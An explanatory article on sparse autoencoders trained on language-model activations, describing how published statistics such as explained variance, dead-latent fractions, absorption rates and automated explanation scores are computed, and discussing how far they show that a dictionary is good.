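# Automated interpretability scores and latent statistics as evidence about a sparse autoencoder

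## Sparse dictionaries and the numbers reported about them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few items from a long learned list, called the dictionary. Researchers hope that people can read the items, since nobody can read the raw activity. Developers who release a dictionary usually publish statistics with it, such as how well another language model can describe the items, how many items are never used, and how often one concept is split across several items. Researchers disagree about how much these statistics show, but outsiders may have little else to judge the dictionary by.

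### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In some layers, each number is the output of one neuron. One way to interpret a neuron is to collect the texts on which it is active and name what they have in common. This works for some neurons, but others, called polysemantic, respond to several unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Polysemantic neurons are not rare. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with about 307,000 neurons, short descriptions by GPT-4 captured more than half of the variation in activity for only 5,203 neurons, according to the Alignment Forum post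 *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*.

The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more variables than it has neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to represent five input variables in two dimensions. When the variables were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each variable was rarely active, the network stored extra ones along overlapping directions. Overlap causes interference, but this does little harm if two rare variables seldom occur together. If large models do the same, the meaningful units are directions that each involve many neurons, and these directions outnumber the neurons.

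Bricken and colleagues add that neurons can end up mixed even without superposition. A model might have one neuron, either on or off, to distinguish four equally common contexts, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires on only one context, the model predicts that token perfectly and otherwise splits its probability evenly among the other three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires on two contexts, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7, so training favours the mixed neuron.

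### What a sparse autoencoder does

An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes an activation vector *x*, multiplies it by a matrix of weights, adds a bias and sets every negative result to zero (the ReLU function). Out comes a vector *h*, usually much longer than *x* and mostly zeros. The decoder multiplies *h* by a second matrix to produce x̂, an approximation of the original. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, the standard suite of tests for these networks, write the basic design as

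$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|h\|_1$$

The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second is the total activity in *h*, and the constant λ sets the trade-off between the two. Later designs enforce sparsity differently. TopK SAEs keep only the K largest entries of *h*, while JumpReLU SAEs zero every entry below a learned threshold. Some designs add an auxiliary term to reactivate inactive units. None of these losses measures whether a unit is meaningful, so people have to work out what each unit means, if anything, after training.

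Each position in *h* is a latent. Its row in the encoder determines when it fires, and its column in the decoder is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides dictionaries of about 16,000 to a million latents for Google's Gemma 3 models. The smallest dictionaries in *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a similar release for the Qwen models, have roughly 32,000 latents, of which 50 or 100 are active on a typical token.

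### Latents and features

Much of the literature calls latents "features", which assumes the disputed claim that they correspond to conceptual features in the model. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four uses of the word: single neurons, directions in activation space, elements of an SAE's dictionary, and nodes in a circuit. The position paper *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) defines a feature in an SAE as the activation of one latent. McDougall and colleagues use "latent" only for the learned direction, to distinguish it from the conceptual features that a language model may represent, and *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) makes the same distinction.

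A feature is a variable that the model itself represents. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) offers a first definition, which requires that some aspect of the model's internals corresponds to an external condition and that the model uses that correspondence to carry out a task. A latent exists as soon as someone trains an SAE, and anyone with the weights can measure it. Claims that a given feature exists, and that some latent corresponds to it, are hypotheses about the model. The general notion of a feature is also unsettled. Elhage and colleagues could not find a definition they were confident in, and Bricken and colleagues stayed agnostic on whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

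### The reported numbers

Two numbers accompany almost every dictionary. L0 is the average number of latents active on one token. Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the SAE rebuilds, which *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) writes as

$$1 - \frac{\sum_j \mathrm{Var}(x_j - \hat{x}_j)}{\sum_j \mathrm{Var}(x_j)}$$

where *j* runs over the entries of the activation vector. Other papers put the mean squared error in the numerator. That version also counts any constant offset in the reconstruction, so the two formulas can give slightly different figures for one dictionary. Researchers read explained variance against L0, because an SAE that may use more latents per token can usually rebuild more.

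A high explained variance can be badly misleading. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B, a model in which a few enormous activation values put about 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. Their SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. The variance outside that direction is only about 0.11% of the total, so leaving a third of it unexplained lowers the total explained variance by only about 0.04 percentage points. The effect is much weaker in models whose variance is spread more evenly.

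Explanation scores are first computed for individual latents. One language model, the explainer, reads texts on which a latent fires and writes a short description. Another, the scorer, tries to predict the latent's behaviour from that description. The simulation score is the correlation between the real activations and the scorer's token-by-token predictions. The detection score measures how well the scorer picks out the texts on which the latent fires, and the fuzzing score measures how well it judges whether marked tokens are the ones that activate the latent. Developers publish an average across latents, often from a small sample. *C²R* (2026), a paper on a new training method, drew 128 latents from each dictionary, gave the explainer 15 texts per latent and tested the scorer on 15 others.

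Dead and dense fractions are computed over the whole dictionary, without a language model as judge. A latent is dead if it never fires over a stated number of tokens and dense if it fires on a large share of them. The cut-offs vary. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) counts a unit as dead if it fires on fewer than one token in a million, and *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) reports that the latents researchers have called dense fire on more than 10% or even 50% of tokens.

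Researchers measure splitting and absorption rates on concepts they pick beforehand. In feature splitting, one concept spreads over several narrower latents. In feature absorption, a general latent fails to fire on some of its cases because a more specific latent carries the concept there. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a latent for words starting with S that fires on 95% of them and misses the rest for no apparent reason. Their absorption test uses the first letters of words, so the rate it produces covers only spelling, even if the dictionary contains thousands of other concepts. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists known failure modes of SAEs, including dead latents, absorption, splitting, duplicate latents, and latents that change from one training run to the next.

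### Why every number is a proxy

Nobody can measure a dictionary's quality directly, because that would require comparing it with a list of the model's true features, which nobody has. When Karvonen and colleagues announced their benchmark, they wrote that "we don't know how to measure how good an SAE is". McDougall and colleagues likewise report no consensus on a reliable metric. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number to guide their training. They tried the total information in the autoencoder and the data, but it did not generally track how interpretable the latents seemed, so they used a combination of manual inspection, firing rates, reconstruction loss and experiments on toy models instead.

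Reconstruction and sparsity are only proxies for how well an SAE helps us understand a model. Karvonen and colleagues imagine an SAE with infinitely many latents and an L0 of 1. It could give every possible activation vector its own latent, which would make its reconstruction and sparsity ideal, but it would be a lookup table and wouldn't help us understand the model.

Artificial data allow a more direct check. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained 35 SAEs on *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a synthetic source of activations that Chanin built with Adrià Garriga-Alonso. It contains 16,384 features with known directions, so latents can be paired with true features and scored on how closely their directions agree. One standard benchmark tests whether a small group of latents is enough to detect a chosen concept. SAEs whose latents agreed better with the true features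 tended to score higher on it, but the scores bunch at the top. On single features, with groups of 16 latents, almost every SAE scored above 99%, though agreement ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Another benchmark, which measures how well deleting a few latents removes a misleading correlation from a classifier, did poorly, ranking a dictionary that was perfect by construction below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Chanin could not check explanation scores this way, because synthetic features have no meaning that a language model could describe.

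### Four claims a reader might draw

Good numbers do not guarantee that a latent's description is accurate about both where the latent fires and where it doesn't. Bricken and colleagues measured both for a latent that they describe as firing on Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fires, and 98% of those on which it fires strongly. The description is therefore mostly right about where the latent fires. It is less accurate about where the latent doesn't fire, because in a random sample the latent did not fire on five instances of the prefix "al-", where a different latent fired.

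An accurate description of a latent doesn't show that the latent is understandable, because the description may be a list of unrelated things, which is the problem with neurons. A latent can also be understandable even when its description is poor. Bricken and colleagues report latents that made no sense at first and became clear on closer inspection.

A more ambitious conclusion is that the latents match the model's own features. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) cautions that being able to label a latent does not show that the label captures its role in the computation. An SAE is trained only on activations, so its latents could in principle reflect patterns in the text that the model never uses. Bricken and colleagues addressed this for a few latents by switching them off and checking that the model's predictions changed as expected. Even a latent that affects predictions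 may combine several of the model's features instead of matching one. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, consider a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might learn those six features. A larger one can lower its L0 by learning all nine combinations, including a "blue square" latent that is easy to describe and understand but is not one of the six features. They found something similar in GPT-2, where a latent for "Einstein" broke down into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

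Finally, even flawless descriptions of every latent in a dictionary would not reveal what the dictionary misses. Leask and colleagues inserted latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones, and some of these latents improved the reconstruction because they carried information that the smaller dictionaries had lacked altogether.

### Three tests of whether a number is checkable

Chanin says a metric should track the truth where it is available, rise during training, vary little between reruns, separate different dictionaries by more than its own noise, and rank them the same way under interchangeable settings. An outsider reading a published number has a somewhat different problem, and three questions cover most of it.

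To recompute a reported number, an outsider needs the SAE's weights, the model's activations on a suitable body of text, and the choices behind the figure: cut-offs, prompts, the explainer and scorer, and the sample of latents. With all of these, explanation scores repeat well. Chanin scored one dictionary of about 65,000 latents five times with different random seeds and got a mean of 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004. Chanin estimates that two single runs must differ by about 0.016 before the difference means anything. Changing the scorer adds variation. In *C²R*, scores from GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5-mini correlated at between 0.81 and 0.94, depending on how the researchers had trained the SAE.

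A score should separate a good dictionary from a null baseline, meaning a deliberately random or untrained one. Chanin points out that an arbitrary function of the latents could be perfectly repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. If random directions earn the same score as trained ones, an outsider who reproduces the score to three decimal places learns nothing about the training.

A number should also be relevant to the claim it is used to support. A detection score is evidence about how accurate the descriptions are and has no direct connection to what the dictionary lacks. Explained variance does relate to what the dictionary lacks, though the Qwen result shows how far off it can be. A dead fraction measures unused capacity, and using it to support any of the four claims requires a further argument.

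## The view that these statistics measure quality

The case for explanation scores starts by treating a description of a latent as a prediction. If someone describes a latent as firing on legal terms, anyone can take a fresh text, guess where the latent will fire, and check. Accurate guesses show that the description captures something true about the latent, even if doubts remain about features, while inaccurate ones show that it is wrong or too vague to be useful. Language models can do the guessing, so researchers can check thousands of latents instead of the few that a person has time to study.

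Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, want to use such scores to show users how far to trust each description and to help researchers tune the model that writes the descriptions. They also think the scores, taken together, can reveal when a whole dictionary is poor. This last use, judging the dictionary rather than its descriptions, matters most to an outsider.

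### Simulation scoring

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI designed the first of these scores, for the neurons of GPT-2, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes how the OpenAI team chose its examples. The team ran 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens through GPT-2 and recorded how strongly each neuron fired on each token. For each neuron, it kept the five excerpts with the highest activations. It gave these to GPT-4 as a list of tokens with their activations, and GPT-4 wrote a short description of the neuron.

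GPT-4 then acted as the scorer. Given the description and some new excerpts without their activations, it predicted how strongly the neuron would fire on each token. There were ten of these excerpts, five containing top activations and five chosen at random, according to *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023). The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the real activations *a* and the simulated ones *s*, taken over all tokens *t*:

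$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(s_t - \bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar s)^2}}$$

A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the real activations, and a score near 0 means that they are no help. Suppose a latent fires on the names of months and, less strongly, on the day numbers next to them. A scorer might make these predictions from two rival descriptions:

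| | We | left | town | on | July | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| Predicted from "dates, especially months" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Predicted from "travel and time" | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

The real activations and the first set of predictions both average 2. Their deviations are (−2, −2, −2, −2, 6, 2) and (−2, −2, −2, −2, 8, 0). The products of the paired deviations add up to 64, and the squared deviations add up to 56 and 80, so the correlation is 64/√(56 × 80), or about 0.96. The same calculation for the vaguer description gives 24/√(56 × 48), or about 0.46. Correlation does not depend on scale, so the first description would have received the same score if the scorer had predicted 5 and 1 instead of 10 and 2.

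Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) applied the procedure to SAEs in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They took a 64-token fragment from each of 50,000 lines of web text and rescaled each latent's activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10. GPT-4 wrote a description of each latent from five of its 20 most strongly activating fragments. GPT-3.5 then simulated the latent on five other strongly activating fragments and five random ones. They included the strongly activating fragments because ten random fragments contain only 640 tokens, which would probably include no strong activation of any but the most common latents.

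Among the first five latents in one dictionary, the description "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11. Vague descriptions don't account for all the low scores, since the more specific "legal terms and court case references" scored only 0.19.

In the model's early layers, the latents scored far higher on average than random directions, the model's own axes, or directions found by two standard methods, principal and independent component analysis. The advantage shrank with depth and had almost disappeared by the final layer. When the researchers scored on random fragments alone, every method's scores fell considerably, but the latents still scored highest, especially in the early layers.

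High simulation scores are also hard to get. When OpenAI announced the original work, it reported that the vast majority of its descriptions scored poorly. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* reports that only about 1,700 of the 307,200 neurons had a description that scored at least 0.8. These results would be odd if the procedure scored every description generously.

Lee and colleagues compared simulation scores with human ratings after simplifying the explainer's prompt. They replaced the long list of tokens and activations with the plain text and a list of the most active tokens. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, the average simulation score rose from 0.17 to 0.21, and the average human rating of the descriptions rose from 3.5 to 4.3 out of 5. With GPT-4 as the explainer, neither the scores nor the ratings changed significantly. The raters were five of the paper's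 authors, but they did not know which prompt had produced which description. The experiment also shows that a low score may result from the explainer rather than the neuron, since the GPT-3.5 descriptions improved while the neurons stayed the same.

### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation takes a lot of compute, because the scorer has to predict a value for every token. It can also score broad descriptions too highly. EleutherAI, the research group behind the Paulo paper, gave the example in 2024 of a latent that fires on the word "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" covers every case where the latent fires and many where it does not, so it has high recall and low precision. The description "'stop' after 'don't'" has high precision but lower recall, because it misses "won't". Under simulation, a scorer given the broad description could predict firing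 on every "stop" and still get a high correlation.

Paulo and colleagues treat a description as a yes-or-no classifier that should separate texts on which the latent fires from texts on which it doesn't. They argue that ignoring the strength of firing loses little. A latent is silent on almost all text, so a predictor given only when the latent fires, and always predicting its average strength at those points, would capture most of the variation in its activation.

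Paulo and colleagues' pipeline first runs 10 million tokens of web text through the model and records where each latent fires. For each latent, the explainer, Meta's open model Llama 3.1 70B, reads 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, with the active tokens marked and their activation strengths listed, and writes a description. They estimate that describing a million latents this way costs about 200 dollars.

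The explainer's description of a latent depends on which excerpts it is given. One latent fires on "buffer", meaning something that separates or protects, but also on "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy". The explainer described only the first sense when it was given only the strongest examples, and its description scored 0.74 on detection. When it was given examples from the whole range of activation, its description also covered the other words and scored 0.93. But for a latent that fires on text about food and leftovers, the wider sample led to a worse description, and the detection score fell from 0.89 to 0.54. On average, descriptions based on the wider sample scored slightly higher.

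In a detection test, the scorer reads the description and five shuffled texts at a time, and answers 1 or 0 for each. To compare descriptions, Paulo and colleagues used 100 texts on which the latent fired, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 on which it did not. A smaller test for the "stop" latent might look like this:

| Text | Does the latent fire? | Answer from "the word 'stop'" | Answer from "'stop' after 'don't'" |
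|---|---|---|---|
| They don't stop at night | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Please don't stop singing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It won't stop raining | Yes | Yes | No |
| We met at the bus stop | No | Yes | No |
| Bread costs more now | No | No | No |
| She plays the cello | No | No | No |

Both descriptions get five of the six sentences right and score 83%, although one is too broad and the other too narrow. The broad description would have scored 100% if a different random sentence had replaced the one about the bus stop. EleutherAI acknowledged this problem, calling randomly chosen counterexamples a weak test of precision.

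In fuzzing, the scorer reads texts with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens activate the latent. For the "stop" latent, "They don't **stop** at night" and "It won't **stop** raining" are marked correctly, while "Please don't stop **singing**" and "It **won't** stop snowing" are not. With the broad description, the scorer judges all four correctly, because none of the misplaced marks falls on "stop". With the narrow description, it gets three right, because it rejects the sentence about rain.

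A description that identifies the right words but not the right contexts can therefore do well on fuzzing and badly on detection. For example, Paulo and colleagues' explainer described one latent in Google's Gemma 2 9B as "verbs that link a subject to additional information", which scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The latent mostly fires on "is" in certain kinds of sentence. A scorer can tell that a marked "is" fits the description, but such verbs also appear in many texts where the latent does not fire. Another latent fires on parts of web addresses. It scored 0.97 on fuzzing, where the scorer only had to recognise a marked address, and 0.19 on simulation, where the scorer had to predict which part of the address the latent would fire on. Because the methods fail in different ways, Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one.

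### Cost and agreement with people

Paulo and colleagues also tried two cheaper kinds of score. Embedding scoring uses a small model to measure how similar each text is to the description. Surprisal scoring checks whether the description makes a text easier for a language model to predict. The table gives the cost of scoring 100,000 latents on 100 texts each, mostly with Llama 70B. It also gives the rank correlations with simulation and with human ratings.

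| Score | Cost in US dollars | Correlation with simulation | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, all tokens at once | 3,600 | – | 0.60 |
| Simulation, token by token | 18,700 | – | – |
| Fuzzing | 676 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Detection | 588 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Embedding | about 50 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Surprisal | not given | 0.15 | 0.34 |

The cheaper form of simulation requires the scorer's probabilities for the tokens in its prompt, which providers of the best closed models do not release. Anyone running simulation with those models has to use the token-by-token version, which costs about 30 times as much as fuzzing or detection.

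The correlations with simulation come from 800 descriptions and the human comparison from 81. People rated how well each description fit at least five texts on a four-point scale, from unrelated to a full account of where the latent fires. Fuzzing scores agreed best with these ratings, and detection scores did about as well as simulation scores while using a fraction of the compute. This is good evidence that the scores measure the accuracy of descriptions, but weaker evidence that they measure whether a latent is understandable, because the raters judged how well a description fit a text, much as the scorer does.

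A test that uses no descriptions gives more direct evidence that latents are understandable. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), the judge sees several texts on which a latent fires and has to find the one intruder on which it doesn't. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. People averaged 65% across 56 latents, and 78% when the texts came from the strongest activations. So for many latents, the texts have something in common that a person can notice and a description could capture.

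Automated descriptions have also improved. In 2023 OpenAI found that GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than people did. In the Paulo experiments, descriptions by Llama 70B and by a human scored almost the same on fuzzing and detection, though the human's scored higher on simulation, with a median of 0.36 against 0.29.

It matters more to an outsider whether a dictionary's typical score reflects its quality. Paulo and colleagues report median fuzzing scores in roughly the order one would hope for. Random descriptions scored 0.51, about chance, and an SAE with random weights scored 0.55. Gemma 2 9B's neurons scored 0.62 when the researchers counted only the 32 most active on each token. The model's 16,000-latent dictionary scored 0.73 and its 131,000-latent dictionary 0.76. The gap between the two trained dictionaries is small compared with the variation within either one, since the middle half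 of the larger dictionary's latents ranged from 0.67 to 0.86. These results support using the scores to tell a trained dictionary from neurons or random weights, but give much less support for ranking two trained dictionaries by a few hundredths.

Researchers use these statistics to rank SAEs. Google DeepMind's *Jumping Ahead* (2024), which introduced JumpReLU SAEs, computed simulation scores for 1,000 latents from each SAE and found that JumpReLU SAEs scored slightly higher than an earlier design. An SAE with random weights scored much lower, though still clearly above zero.

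### Scoring what a latent does

These scores all concern the texts that activate a latent, but some latents are easier to understand through their effects. Paulo and colleagues describe one that makes the model produce words about reputation. The texts that activate it have no simple theme, and its detection score was only 0.6. OpenAI had already listed this as a limitation of its method. A neuron that fires on full stops might help predict a capital letter or count sentences, and a description of its inputs would not distinguish the two.

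Intervention scoring addresses this by turning the latent up while the model writes. The explainer describes the effect based on which next words became more likely. The score is how much more probability the scorer assigns to that description after text written with the intervention than after text written without it. A strong enough intervention can make any model repeat itself in an easily described way, so the researchers compare interventions of equal strength, measured by how far they shift the model's predictions.

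Latents from a trained SAE had higher intervention scores than latents from a random one, especially under stronger interventions. Intervention scores were slightly negatively correlated with fuzzing scores, so a latent with a poor fuzzing score may still have an effect that is easy to describe. A low average on fuzzing or detection is therefore weaker evidence against an SAE than it seems.

### SAEBench's version of the test

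SAEBench includes a standard form of the detection test, which several later papers have adopted. The explainer reads marked windows of text from around a latent's activations. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), which uses the SAEBench pipeline, the explainer reads 15 windows. Ten have the highest activations, and the other five are "importance-weighted", meaning they are picked with probability proportional to their activation.

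The scorer then receives 14 other windows, shuffled and without marks. As Karvonen and colleagues specify, 2 have top activations, 2 are importance-weighted and 10 are random. The scorer lists the windows on which it expects the latent to fire. If *y* is 1 for a window on which the latent really fires and 0 otherwise, and ŷ is the scorer's answer, the score for one latent is its accuracy over the 14 windows:

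$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{14}\sum_{i=1}^{14} \mathbf{1}[\hat y_i = y_i]$$

If a latent fires on all four chosen windows and none of the random ones, a judge that picks those four and wrongly adds a fifth gets 13 out of 14, or 0.93. A judge that picks only two of the four and no others gets 12 out of 14, or 0.86. The latent is usually silent on most of the windows, so even a useless description can score well above zero. The dictionary's published score is the mean over 1,000 latents sampled from those that are not dead. Karvonen and colleagues draw the windows from 2 million tokens of text and use GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, as the judge.

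Later papers use the same basic test with different details. *DLM-Scope* (2026), a set of SAEs for language models that generate text by diffusion, uses the same judge and also scores up to 1,000 latents per SAE, but on 5 million tokens. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* uses a different judge and lists 10 importance-weighted windows and 2 random ones for scoring, the reverse of the original. This may be an error in the write-up. If it isn't, the latent fires on about 12 of the 14 windows instead of about 4, and the two sets of scores are not comparable even though they share a name.

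*Shaped SAEs* (October 2026) also publishes a detection score, but the scorer has to separate eight windows that strongly activate the latent from eight that strongly activate other latents. The paper reports balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates on the two groups, so a scorer that always answered "no" would get 50%. An outsider who sees only the words "detection score" cannot tell which of these tests a developer ran.

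### Why developers add other figures

Explanation scores leave out latents that rarely fire, since neither the explainer nor the scorer would have enough examples. Cunningham and colleagues skipped any latent active in fewer than 20 of their 50,000 fragments. *DLM-Scope* requires an estimated 15 activations in 5 million tokens, and *Shaped SAEs* requires 20 activating windows. A dictionary could therefore have an excellent average score even if half of its latents were useless.

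When Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on MLP layers, they sometimes found that fewer than half of a dictionary's latents were active enough to score. Publishing the fraction of dead latents alongside the average score makes it visible when the average leaves out much of a dictionary. In the post announcing SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues treat dead latents as wasted capacity and track dense latents because these tend to be less interpretable.

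Explanation scores can easily miss absorption. If the latent for words starting with S doesn't activate on "short" because the latent for "short" already encodes the first letter, "words starting with S" still describes almost everything the S latent does. A test with 14 windows would rarely include an exception, so the latent could score very well. An absorption rate is meant to detect this defect.

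Checking one statistic against another can also prevent a wrong conclusion about an SAE design. In December 2024 Karvonen and colleagues reported that SAEs with the basic ReLU design suffered less from absorption than newer designs. After they improved the training of the ReLU SAEs, these had the highest absorption of all. On inspection, they concluded that the earlier ReLU SAEs had probably scored well on absorption because so many of their latents were dead.

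### The case for a battery of measures

Karvonen and colleagues conclude that because no metric is ideal, researchers should use a varied set. Their benchmark, SAEBench, has eight metrics, covering whether latents match known concepts, whether a language model can describe them, how well the SAE preserves the model's behaviour, and whether separate concepts have separate latents. They required every metric to be automatic, reproducible and quick enough to run routinely, and applied the metrics to more than 200 SAEs of seven designs.

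Their best evidence for this approach is the Matryoshka SAE, which learns general and specific latents together in a nested hierarchy. It reconstructs activations slightly less well than some other designs at the same sparsity, so anyone choosing by reconstruction alone would have passed over it. But it came first on five of the eight measures at the levels of sparsity that researchers normally use.

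Improving one measure can also make another worse. When Karvonen and colleagues increased dictionary size from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, explanation scores and reconstruction generally improved, but absorption got worse in every design, though only slightly in the Matryoshka SAEs. Lowering L0 often improved explanation scores but also increased absorption. A developer could therefore raise a published explanation score by choosing a larger or sparser dictionary, while making absorption worse and not reporting it. Karvonen and colleagues refuse to combine the measures into one score because the weights would be arbitrary and a single score would hide these trade-offs.

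Karvonen and colleagues also admit that "gains on proxy metrics do not reliably translate to better practical performance". By proxies they mean mainly sparsity and reconstruction, which they regard as necessary but not sufficient. Explanation scores often fail to distinguish one SAE design from another. They add that these scores may miss what researchers learn by studying latents by hand, and that the measures based on labelled concepts cover only a fraction of each dictionary. Simpler methods beat SAEs on several of the benchmark's tasks, so even the best dictionary in a comparison may not be the best tool for the task.

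Karvonen and colleagues designed most of SAEBench's measures to compare SAEs trained on the same model. They advise researchers with a new method to train several SAEs at different levels of sparsity and evaluate them against directly comparable baselines, because a single comparison could reflect noise or a difference in L0. Outsiders learn much less when a developer publishes only one score for one dictionary.

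## The view that good statistics do not show a good dictionary, and the middle view

Sceptics accept that a good dictionary will probably score well. They reject the step back from a high score to a good dictionary, which works only if bad dictionaries score badly. Bayes' rule shows how much depends on this:

$$\frac{P(\text{good}\mid\text{high score})}{P(\text{bad}\mid\text{high score})}=\frac{P(\text{high score}\mid\text{good})}{P(\text{high score}\mid\text{bad})}\times\frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{bad})}$$

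Suppose a reader initially thinks a dictionary is as likely to be good as bad, and that 95% of good dictionaries score above 0.85. A score above 0.85 then raises the probability that the dictionary is good to about 90% if only 10% of bad dictionaries score that high, but to only 51% if 90% of them do. In the second case, a low score would be stronger evidence than a high one, because it would lower the probability to 33%. The reader cannot tell which case applies from a published score alone.

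Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write that passing standard benchmarks "may be necessary but is not sufficient" evidence of a meaningful decomposition. As part of their case, they tested four SAE designs, each with the right number of latents and the right L0, on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, even though TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered only 7–9%, almost all of them the most common ones. In an easier setting, with all features equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, so the failure does not affect every SAE.

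*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes a more general argument. In 2009, neuroscientists showed a dead salmon photographs of people in social situations, and the standard analysis of the time found brain regions that seemed to respond. The analysis had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. The paper gives a similar example using BERT, a language model, with its weights replaced by random ones. Some of the activations correlated with whether film reviews were positive, and a simple classifier trained on the activations did better than chance. The random network had learned nothing about sentiment, but its activations depended on the words in the review.

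Comparing a result with one from a random network catches many errors of this kind, but the paper calls this "a low bar". Several incompatible explanations may fit a network equally well and all pass this test, as could two quite different dictionaries.

### An audit of neuron descriptions

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Jing Huang, Atticus Geiger and colleagues tested OpenAI's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL. They drew 300 neurons at random from the roughly 1,700 whose descriptions had a simulation score of at least 0.8.

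They treated each description as a claim that the neuron fires on everything the description covers and nothing else. To find text that the description covered but the neuron ignored, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put each into a sentence. To find the opposite error, they searched a large corpus for tokens on which the neuron fired and asked GPT-3.5 whether the description covered them. They checked the sentences by hand, found more than 95% of them valid and excluded the rest.

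If *D* is the set of test strings that the description covers and *F* the set on which the neuron fires, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{|D\cap F|}{|D|},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{|D\cap F|}{|F|}$$

and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Average precision was 0.64 and average recall 0.50. In other words, the neurons stayed silent on about a third of what their descriptions covered, and the descriptions missed half of what the neurons fired on. The mean F1 was 0.56. Descriptions paired with random neurons scored 0.00, so the real ones clearly carried some information. But the simulation score did not show which of the 300 descriptions were more accurate, since its correlation with F1 was −0.1.

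That correlation calls for some caution because all 300 neurons scored at least 0.8, and a score can separate good descriptions from terrible ones and still fail to rank the ones near the top. The audit also counted any activation above zero as firing, whereas OpenAI had claimed only that a score above 0.8 meant the description accounted for most of the neuron's strongest activations. Some of the missed cases may therefore be weak activations.

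Some errors had a pattern. A neuron described as "days of the week" did not fire on days unless they followed the word "on", and it also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed "on". Another neuron, described as responding to small or minor changes, responded about as strongly to major ones. In most cases, though, the text that a description missed was unrelated to it but formed a coherent group of its own, as one would expect from polysemantic neurons.

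### How a half-wrong description can earn a perfect score

Huang and colleagues use an imaginary neuron that fires only on "2000" to explain how such descriptions could score so well. The neuron's description is "year 2000 and 2001". If half of the test strings contain "2000" and the other half contain "2001", the description has a precision of 0.5.

In the five top-activating excerpts of OpenAI's simulation test, the scorer predicts that the neuron will fire on "2000" and is right. In the five random ones, the description can cause a mistake only if an excerpt happens to contain "2001". If a share *p* of all excerpts contain it, the probability of this is

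$$1-(1-p)^5\approx 5p$$

If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the test has about a 0.5% chance of catching the error. The other 99.5% of the time, the half-wrong description gets a perfect score, assuming the scorer gets everything else right. This calculation leaves out the top five excerpts, where "2001" may well appear near "2000", so a real test would catch this particular error somewhat more often. With random excerpts alone, the test would need almost 700 for an even chance of catching it.

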